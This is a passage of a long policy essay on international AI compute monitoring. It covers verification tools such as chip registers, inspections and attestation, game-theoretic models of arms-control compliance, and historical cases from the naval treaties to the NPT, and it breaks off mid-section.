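# Why States Would Join an International Compute Monitoring Regime, and How Their Compliance Can Be Judged

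## What a compute monitoring regime would ask of a state

A compute monitoring regime is an international agreement under which states declare how much AI computing power ("compute") they hold and let others check the declarations. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, where companies and governments train AI systems and run them for users. No compute monitoring regime is in force as of December 2026. Knowledge of how one would work comes from proposals, research on the tools inspectors would need, and older arms control treaties, which dealt with warheads, missiles and reactors.

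This kind of checking is called verification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what states might want to verify about each other's AI: the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, the results of those tests, the uses of the finished system, and the amount of compute used. Most of these are facts about software, which is easy to copy and hide. Compute is the exception, and most proposals start with it.

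### Why chips are the thing to count

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this unit to estimate the compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and two other American developers. It gives each estimate a 90% credible interval, so outsiders have only a range even for these closely watched companies.

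The case for monitoring chips rests mostly on arithmetic. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best, and perhaps half that in practice. The largest known training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the lower rate, such a run would take one chip more than 30,000 years and a hundred thousand chips just under four months, which is why developers need very large buildings. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described developers amassing hundreds of thousands of chips, and soon millions.

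An installation on that scale needs a lot of power, cooling and networking. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large run can leave evidence before the model is complete. The chips also pass through a narrow supply chain. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a proposed US–China deal, only a few firms can design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

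Chip supply is also very uneven. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Production is a poor guide to holdings, since Chinese firms also use foreign chips. Still, any regime would begin with a leader (the state with more compute or capability when the deal is made) and a follower some way behind, and the same rule would require them to give up different things.

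States worry about capability, and compute is only a proxy for it. Daley notes that a finished model can gain new abilities when its owner lets it compute for longer on each question, with no new training run to detect. Training methods also improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so a threshold written into a treaty would start to become outdated as soon as the treaty was signed.

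### From declarations to devices on the chips

A monitoring state wants to know whether the other side's declaration is true and whether it is complete. Inspectors can test its truth by visiting the listed sites. Completeness is much harder to test, because a state can leave things out in several ways. It can run unlisted work on a listed cluster, keep whole data centres off the list, or scatter chips in lots too small to notice. Computing power that a member holds but has not declared is its covert capacity. The measures below, ordered by how intrusive they are, work much better on declared compute than on covert capacity.

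**Declarations** are the first and least demanding requirement. A government lists its data centres, its chips and perhaps the large uses of them. The list includes only what the government is willing to disclose, but monitors can check it against later evidence. It also gives them a map of the state's computing industry, possibly including sites that serve its armed forces. A domestic version might come sooner. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports.

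**Chip registers** track chips from factory to owner. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes one design, in which chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips register with the government and submit to inspection, and customers need further permission to resell. Monitors can use a register to check a state's declaration, since the number of chips made, minus those scrapped or exported, should equal the number declared. New chips are easier to register than those already sold, for which Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records with mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to sites the inspectors suspect). The paperwork costs little compared with the chips. The loss of sovereignty is a greater burden, because a state that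 joins gives a rival some say over whom its companies may supply.

**Inspections** require a state to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Inspectors can count the chips, compare the count with the register, and check how the chips are connected, which matters because a large run needs them to work together. According to Daley, a monitor checking a declared run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. This transparency–security trade-off also arose in nuclear arms control. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and Washington was asking for seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgments about how much doubt a government could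 live with. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

**Continuous records** are meant to show what chips do between inspections. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of every job its chips run, including the type of work, the user, the model, the data and the chip-hours. The paper argues that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even with companies under heavy pressure to cheat. That figure is the paper's own estimate for companies, and nobody has tried the scheme on a hostile government.

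**Hardware attestation** relies less on the monitored side's own records. The chip, or a device next to it, issues cryptographic statements about the chip's work without exposing the model or the data. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a version that rival states could fit to existing data centres. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo (2026) puts the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the addition to each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1% of its cost, which is modest by the industry's standards. The risk to secrecy is a greater burden. Daley warns that even a series of summary attestations may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival can store the data and analyse it again with better tools. Under the chip rules that Astral Codex Ten describes,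 chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States stop them at any time, which would require a state to give up far more sovereignty than monitoring does.

The last part of this is not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, is more hopeful about the medium term and says that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. These judgments are compatible, but they imply that a state joining in 2026 would be accepting cruder and more intrusive methods, hoping to replace them with discreet ones later.

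No device removes the need for trust. Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties would still have to trust the baseline declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. This seems right, and the baseline is the weakest point, because even a perfect record of every declared chip would not reveal undeclared ones.

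### Warning, cap or halt

How much a state has to accept depends on what the monitoring is for. It could serve at least three bargains, and people who favour "compute monitoring" do not always have the same one in mind.

The mildest kind of regime would only give states warning of each other's large training runs. Daley's reference case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size, and to prohibit such runs unless they are declared and monitored. Both countries could still develop AI as fast as they like, and each would be protected from surprise.

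A cap limits how fast states may advance AI capability. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, recommends a "Plan A" in which the two countries move nearly all chips into data centres that each side can audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, so that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. *AI 2040* gives this plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

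A regime could also require states to halt large training runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 equivalents together outside a monitored facility. It would also restrict research into better training methods, and it could last for decades.

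These bargains put very different demands on the inspectors. To provide a warning, they need to detect huge undeclared runs early. Daley says that an alert after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. To enforce a halt, inspectors also need to detect small runs. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about four years at half speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10²². A single rack just within the limit could therefore carry out a run that needs approval under the agreement. Auditing errors matter too. Dean and Larsen hope for a 6% error, and if that means the share of compute whose use auditors get wrong, it amounts to 60,000 chips in a fleet of a million H100e, enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. An error of that size is tolerable for estimating roughly how fast a rival is moving, but far too large for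 enforcing a halt.

The regimes also differ in what a state gives up. Under a warning regime it loses some secrecy. Under Plan A it must also slow its AI development, though it can continue. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative may be human extinction. A government that does not share that belief will weigh the drawbacks differently.

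Yet the first steps would look similar. Plan A begins with public declarations of compute and a temporary pause in training, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*. Scher and colleagues propose confidence-building and transparency measures leading up to their halt. Publishing a list of data centres therefore does not show which of these agreements a government wants, or whether it wants any of them.

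### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not yet reached these requirements in their talks. American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, around the time of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but the two governments promised further talks on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. By 12 November, the two sides were still developing the channel and also planned to exchange good practice in testing advanced models (EconoTimes,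 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*).

The AI commitments reported from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November do not require either country to declare chips or admit inspectors. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, just after Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. Euronews ran a less warm headline the same day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most specific commitment was reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that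 use AI.

The talks could still lay useful groundwork. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use them to prepare verification measures. Daley points to a precedent of sorts in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But Daley doubts that there will be two decades to do the same for AI.

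A state that joined a compute monitoring regime would open some of its most valuable industrial sites to a rival, pay for the monitoring, and, in the stricter versions, slow its AI development or stop it altogether. It might accept these terms to restrain a rival that takes on the same limits, preserve a lead, gain time, or hide covert capacity behind a respectable declaration. It might also want to collect rewards, escape penalties or see inside the rival's data centres. Governments with any of these motives could sign the same text, so the other members would have to judge a state's motives and compliance from the terms it asked for and what it did after joining.

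## Joining to restrain a rival

A state that sincerely joins a compute monitoring regime does so to restrain a rival. It accepts limits on its own AI development, or agrees to give warning of it, because it values the same limits or warning from its rival more than what it gives up. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *total research transparency would be nice* attributes the appeal of Plan A to joint regulation, which would let the United States and China take the time they need to become confident that their systems are safe, without each worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

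A sincere state can still be tempted to cheat. It would rather have both sides hold back than neither, but it might like it even better if only the rival held back. So the case for joining needs more than goodwill. It has four premises:

1. An AI race is costly or dangerous.
2. Both states would therefore rather hold back together than race.
3. If either cheated, the other would notice in time to do something about it.
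4. Each can tolerate the amount of watching that this requires.

If all four are true, both states should join, and neither has to trust the other's intentions. But states have rarely managed to stop arms races, even though many have been costly and dangerous. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and a deal that preserved the balance of power at lower cost would have left everyone better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the obstacle is a transparency–security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove compliance may also show a rival where to strike. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, cannot be the whole story, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

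### When a state's own intelligence is enough

Their model has two states, A and B, which bargain over something both want, such as territory or influence. In each period A either proposes a division or takes some costly action, which could be war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the division, it then decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. The investment may fail, in which case B can try again. If it succeeds, everyone learns of it at once and B can demand a larger share from then on. A may miss an investment, but it never sees one that did not happen. (Occasional false alarms would make deals harder to sustain without changing the main results.)

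Without a deal, B arms, and A either accepts this, arms in response, or goes to war. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with a better share. If A catches B cheating, the reward ends and both act as they would have without a deal.

Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A has only its national technical means, the intelligence it can gather without B's cooperation. A deal can then hold if and only if

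δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one, and is less than 1;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret investment produces the new arms;
- k is what that investment costs B;
- τ is the chance that A detects the investment;
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new arms;
- V is what B could expect if the deal collapsed before it had them;
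- S is the surplus, meaning the total value at stake minus what A and B would have between them if the deal collapsed.

The left side is what B stands to lose by cheating. B loses its reward if the investment succeeds, because A then learns of it, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The reward cannot be larger than S, because A would do better to abandon the deal than to give B more. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating, which is the chance of getting the new arms multiplied by the improvement they would bring, minus the cost of the investment.

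Take δ = 0.95, λ = 0.05, k = 0.02, S = 1 and W − V = 6. The right side is −0.02 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 6 = 0.265. If A has a 10% chance of detecting an investment, the left side is 0.95 × (0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) × 1, or about 0.138. B would gain by cheating, A knows this, and there is no deal. If the chance of detection is 30%, the left side rises to about 0.318 and the deal holds. The turning point is about 24%. A chance this low can deter B because B faces it again in each period of investment. Over five such periods, A would have about a 75% chance of noticing.

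B is more tempted to arm if it can do so faster or if the new arms would make a bigger difference. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state with advanced nuclear technology. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter much more when the rival has none.

A compute regime would have to restrain both sides, a case Coe and Vaynman model in their appendix. Mutual restraint is fairer than one-sided restraint but harder to sustain, because the same surplus must cover both states' temptations. If the example's figures apply to both states, the detection rate each needs rises from 24% to about 53%.

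### How inspections can sink a deal

When A's own intelligence falls short, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned only whether B was arming, some level of imperfect inspection would support a deal however strongly B was tempted to arm.

But inspectors may also learn where B is weak, and then A might do better to attack or out-arm B than to keep its word. B has an extra option too, which is to throw the inspectors out and arm openly. A deal with inspections therefore has to pass a second test as well:

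1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what A could expect from a conflict it started while B was still open to inspection. The left side combines what A could get by exploiting its access with what B could get by shutting A out. The right side is the total value of everything in dispute over all periods. If the left side is larger, no division of that value can keep both states in the deal.

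In the example, the whole is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose that a collapse would leave A with 16 and B with 3, and that new arms would raise B's 3 to 9. The surplus is the remaining 1. The second test then requires X to be no more than about 16.72, so inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict by at most about 0.72.

Now suppose that A's own intelligence gives it a 10% detection rate, and that each additional ten percentage points shifts some expected value in a conflict from B to A. The outcome depends on the size of that shift.

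| Value shifted per extra ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | no limit | Yes |
| 0.2 | 26% | 46% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 29% | 24% | No |

In the last row, the deal becomes unsafe at 24%, the level at which detection would have been good enough if inspections had exposed nothing. Deterring B now requires 29%, because A must receive more to stop it from exploiting what it has learned, which leaves less to reward B. By 29%, however, inspections have exposed so much that A would rather break the deal. This can happen even if neither state is acting in bad faith.

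The steepness of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and on the state that has it. Small objects that a state can make quickly in many places need more intrusive inspections. Inspections are also riskier for a government that keeps many secrets near the relevant sites. In Coe and Vaynman's comparison, a country where the army runs the sites and the government hides a good deal else has much more to fear from the same inspector than one where civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on them.

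### Disarmament between the wars and in the Cold War

After the First World War the great powers tried to limit their armies, navies and air forces. They succeeded only with navies, most famously in the Washington Naval Treaty. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships without inspectors. Armies and aircraft were harder to limit, because a country with conscription could expand its army quickly and factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers.

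Inspections could have dealt with this. Allied officers had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France wanted inspections in any wider agreement. Britain refused, and Coe and Vaynman quote cabinet papers from the early 1930s to show why. The Admiralty admitted that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against German attack, and inspections might have shown the French that the promise was worth little. Although Britain had no violation to hide, its wish to conceal this weakness was enough to help block general disarmament.

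American and Soviet officials faced the same difficulty. In a 1951 estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their appendix, the CIA observed that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would also increase the risk of revealing sensitive American information. The agency then analysed which side would gain more from what inspectors learned incidentally.

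In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. The SALT I agreements of 1972 covered much the same weapons and succeeded without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos and submarines, though not the missiles themselves. The negotiators chose to limit launchers because they could see them.

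The third Cold War case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which did need inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. In the first round of talks, Washington demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors moving freely around its own factories. The later proposal gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less risky, concluding that their generals resisted them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

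Much of this evidence comes from what officials told each other in private, so it is good evidence that they worried about exposure, but weaker evidence that exposure decided the outcomes. A freeze in 1964 would have locked in the Soviet Union's disadvantage in missiles, so it had reason to refuse even if inspections were harmless. Coe and Vaynman also cannot measure W or S for any of these governments, so they infer from the documents whether each side thought the trade-off was severe. Their remaining case, Iraq after the Gulf War, relies on similar reasoning about a ruler who feared for his life.

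*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which shares an author with the account above, explains SALT I somewhat differently. It argues that the missiles had changed as well as the satellites. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so American intelligence could see the rockets without being sure what they were for. By the early 1970s, the military missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, which made them easy to tell apart. Both explanations imply a higher τ. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because in the second explanation detection depends on what the monitored side builds as well as on the quality of the other side's cameras.

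### Where data centres fall

Vaynman and Volpe sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the technology spreads through the armed forces and the economy (integration). A monitor needs more access when distinguishability is low, and that access reveals more sensitive information when integration is high.

They apply this to 24 weapon technologies and 29 episodes. Long-range missiles after 1970 were easy to distinguish and had few uses, and the superpowers limited them. Warships are easy to distinguish but have many uses, so states limited them while avoiding inspections or keeping them narrow. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But it is fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so governments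 could admit inspectors without revealing much about their other forces.

Arms control is hardest when a technology has many uses and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and place drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, motor vehicles and post-1970 space technology in it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. The failure to ban anti-satellite weapons is typical. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the superpowers failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban.

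Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone too. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and showing a rival that code could expose the workings of many other systems. However, they are judging military AI systems. Their data set excludes both the means of production and components such as microprocessors, so it does not cover data centres.

Where data centres fall on the two dimensions depends on what a rule covers. The buildings are easy to recognise, and Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare. It is much harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Daley notes that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which is about as integrated as a technology can be. A rule about how many chips a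 state has therefore resembles a limit on warships, while a rule about what the chips may compute falls in or near the dead zone.

An agreement to give warning of large training runs looks like the mildest bargain on offer, but it requires monitors to tell a training run from other work. Shutting down the data centres would be far easier to check, but also far more drastic. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. The powers would then not have needed to distinguish lorries from military transport, but nobody would have wanted to live with such a ban. States that want to keep using AI have to accept the harder verification problem.

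Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with a technology rather than whether they have it. They acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the harm has occurred. Governments might accept that limitation for a rule against, say, AI-assisted attacks on power grids. But regulating use would not help a state that fears the creation of a system it could not counter.

### Can inspectors see less?

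The INF sensor suggests a better approach, which Daley calls filterability and wants to require in any AI regime. Monitoring equipment should separate one fact, whether the state is complying, from everything else it picks up. A technical body would specify in advance what each device could reveal beyond that fact, then test how much leaked when someone questioned the device repeatedly or combined its answers with other data. The inspected state could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors would look away.

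In the table above, a filter that cut the value shifted from 0.5 to 0.2 would make an impossible deal possible. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it "conjecture" that the same can work against a hostile government. Filters also apply only to the regime's own channels, so they cannot stop an intelligence agency from combining the regime's reports with satellite images, hiring patterns and publications.

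Daley adds that these problems reinforce each other. A state that fears what a rival might infer will release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the deal can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which make the original fear worse. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it improves both detection and spying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, each level of detection comes with a fixed amount of exposure. If Daley is right, AI will keep changing that amount, and a deal that was safe when signed might not stay safe.

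Another option is a neutral inspectorate that tells each side only whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this could, in principle, avoid the trade-off altogether. For it to work, both states would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the rival's spies had not infiltrated it.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Detection has to come early enough for the other state to respond. Coe and Vaynman build this into their model by assuming short periods, so B can achieve little in any one of them before A reacts. That was a safe assumption for battleships, which took years to build.

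Joining to restrain a rival may not be safe for AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under Plan A companies would publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. The number of publicly known but banned methods would grow while companies and countries accumulated chips. A defector could then use all the banned methods almost at once. Forethought warns that a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week.

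In the example, raising W − V from 6 to 15, so that the new capability would give B most of what is in dispute, increases the detection rate required to deter B from 24% to about 71%. If the chance of success in each period also doubles, to 10%, the deal fails even with certain detection, because B's likely gain before A can act exceeds anything A could offer it. So the result that good enough monitoring can always support a deal holds only if cheating is slow. If it is fast, states would have to slow the breakout as well as improve monitoring, for instance by limiting how many chips anyone may gather in one place.

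Supporters of Plan A have a reasonable answer on hidden data centres. *additional research for plan a*, a LessWrong page about the plan, includes an estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. A reply on another LessWrong page, *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, argues that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to get help from the best legal AI systems, since monitors would be watching their use. That makes a small hidden project look unpromising, but it does less to answer Forethought, which also worries about the large stocks of compute that the plan would let companies and countries build up openly.

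States might respond slowly to a violation even if they detect it quickly. In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air and each side knows that the other can see them. For AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous. A state that expected its rival to spend weeks arguing over the evidence would have less to fear from detection.

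### Does shared fear remove the temptation?

Some people think the worry about cheating is overdone. Readers debated this under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One thought that if there were enough political will for the deal, the United States and China would both be too afraid of AI to want to attempt a covert project.

Another reader replied that the game theory does not support this, because each country can gain an advantage over the other by building AI somewhat more powerful than would be best for both. If they think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. The first reader answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even against their immediate interest. The second agreed but pointed out that honour is a different reason from fear. On this view, fear determines where the limit should be,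 while honour and transparency, among other things, determine whether states respect it.

A simple calculation helps separate the two positions. Suppose a state that exceeds the limit gains an advantage worth g at its rival's expense and adds a danger worth d for each of them. If both exceed it, the advantages cancel and each faces a danger of 2d, so both gain from a treaty whenever d is greater than zero. But each is tempted to cheat whenever g is greater than d. Fear of the danger removes that temptation only when d is greater than g, and a state in that position would hold back without a treaty.

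Another comment in the thread makes a similar point. If both governments had an efficient method for building superintelligence, and each could use it without the other knowing, they would need to be far more convinced of the danger to refrain from using it than to support a deal they could verify.

The second reader seems to have the stronger argument. A treaty is most useful to governments that fear a race but would still like to win it, and fear alone will not stop those governments from cheating. Fear does make very dangerous breaches less attractive, so a frightened government that cheated would probably cheat by less. The first reader also gave a much better reason to expect compliance, the risk of detection and punishment, which does not depend on fear of AI. In a world that had gone so far as to dismantle its chip industry, this reader thought it over 70% likely that spies would uncover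 a covert project and that the other side would then bomb it.

Fear of a common danger also does not settle who gets what. Friedman argues that *AI 2040* confuses a shared interest with a bargain that each side has an incentive to keep. The United States and China could agree that uncontrolled AI would be a disaster and still disagree over who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds, and who may inspect sites with links to the military.

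### The state that expects to win

The assumption that both sides prefer joint restraint is most doubtful for the state that is ahead. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings makes sense when both states expect AI development to continue, neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of concealment.

If a leader expects its advantage to be large, lasting and decisive, monitoring would warn its rival in time to catch up, steal the technology or attack the project. The follower would welcome that warning, but the leader would give up the advantage it values most. Daley concludes that such a leader has no incentive to take part, and that verification cannot create a common interest where there is none.

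Unequal benefits do not by themselves rule out a deal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal depends on whether there is a surplus, not on how it is divided, so a follower could in principle compensate a leader with concessions on trade or territory. But a leader that expects to win nearly everything without a deal would want concessions worth about as much.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might agree to Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. By the same reasoning, a tie would leave the United States worse off. In its exchange with the critic, the AI Futures Project accepts that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal. The critic doubts that China sees itself as falling behind in any way that matters, putting the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and noting that China leads in electricity, batteries,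 industrial robots and much else. If China is confident of catching up, it may see no need for one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

A country's leaders may also have different interests from the country as a whole. A commenter on the plan's announcement objected that *AI 2040* explains why a deal would be good for China but not why it would be good for Xi Jinping and his circle, whose power it might reduce. Another replied that losing the race would put those leaders in much greater danger, but that they do not yet seem to realize this and, like the American government, treat AI as one more important economic and military technology.

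So the sincere motive is strongest when neither government is sure who will win and both believe the loser would suffer badly. A state with some doubts about its lead might also want an agreement, but it would have good reason to seek one that kept it ahead.

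## Joining to freeze a lead

A state that is ahead can use an agreement to stay ahead. It accepts monitoring and limits on its own compute because the same limits preserve a balance that already favours it. A government with this motive wants to stop its rival from gaining on it, and need not care much about the dangers of AI.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different belief about what causes war. People who blame the arms industry and its allies in government want disarmament, which shrinks the arsenals and weakens the organisations behind them. People who blame certain weapons, especially those that reward striking first, want stability, so they would limit those weapons and leave defensive ones alone. People who blame certain states want advantage, so they would keep dangerous weapons away from aggressive countries and preserve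 the military edge of peaceful ones. Maurer warns against dismissing this last purpose as a cynical ploy. If peace depends on the right country being stronger, a treaty that keeps it stronger serves peace, but most governments think their own country is the right one.

A state that joins to freeze a lead can gain an advantage without cheating, unlike one that joins to hide chips, which gains only if it breaks the rules undetected. It benefits when every member, itself included, keeps the rules, and it has good reason to want strict checks on rivals that are behind, since it would lose that benefit if they caught up in secret. The risk is that it will leave the regime. According to Maurer, advocates of advantage treat agreements as temporary tools, useful until the balance of power changes.

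Maurer suggests several reasons the other side might sign. It may be fooled about what the terms will do. Its leader may want a diplomatic success badly enough to make concessions for one, as some observers think Gorbachev did. Each side may gain an advantage in a different area. Or the two sides may disagree about the future, with each expecting the agreement to favour it.

### Battleships at ten to six

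The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, which allowed Japan six tons for every ten American tons. Japan had asked for seven, because its naval planners reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. A ratio of ten to seven would have given the Americans 1.43 times Japan's tonnage, just below that threshold, but ten to six gave them 1.67 times. American codebreakers had been reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that Japan would settle for six.

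Japan had two good reasons to settle. Maurer emphasises the first, that the United States promised in return not to fortify bases in the Western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in Northeast Asia. A fleet is less effective than its tonnage suggests when it has to fight thousands of miles from a defended harbour. Second, Japan would otherwise have had to race the United States, which had a much larger economy and a big building programme under way. Japan wanted a better ratio than six tons to America's ten, but a decade of racing would quite possibly have left it with a worse one.

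The bargain lasted until officers who had always resented the ratio prevailed in Tokyo. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty. At the London conference that followed, it demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum tonnage for everyone, and walked out when Britain and the United States refused. A common limit would have let Japan build until its navy matched theirs, which the ratio prevented, so the follower had reason to want the change and the leaders had reason to refuse it. Japan may, however, have only wanted an excuse to leave.

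Leaving the naval treaties turned out badly for Japan even before its war with the United States began. The treaties had limited American shipbuilding too, and in 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%, far more than Japan could match.

### Closing the nuclear club

Two leaders can also freeze a lead together, against everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, does this by setting a cutoff date for official nuclear powers. According to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty, the cutoff was New Year's Day 1967, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other state was to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would work towards eliminating their own arsenals. The five could join without giving up any warheads, which makes compliance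 easy for them.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the NPT rests on collusion between the superpowers. Earlier accounts treated the treaty either as a cartel, in which the strong coerce the weak, or as a grand bargain, which most states join willingly. Coe and Vaynman think neither account is sufficient alone. Coercing every state would take too many resources, so the regime is workable only if most states comply voluntarily. But a few states want nuclear weapons regardless, and their neighbours will forgo them only if they expect someone to stop those few.

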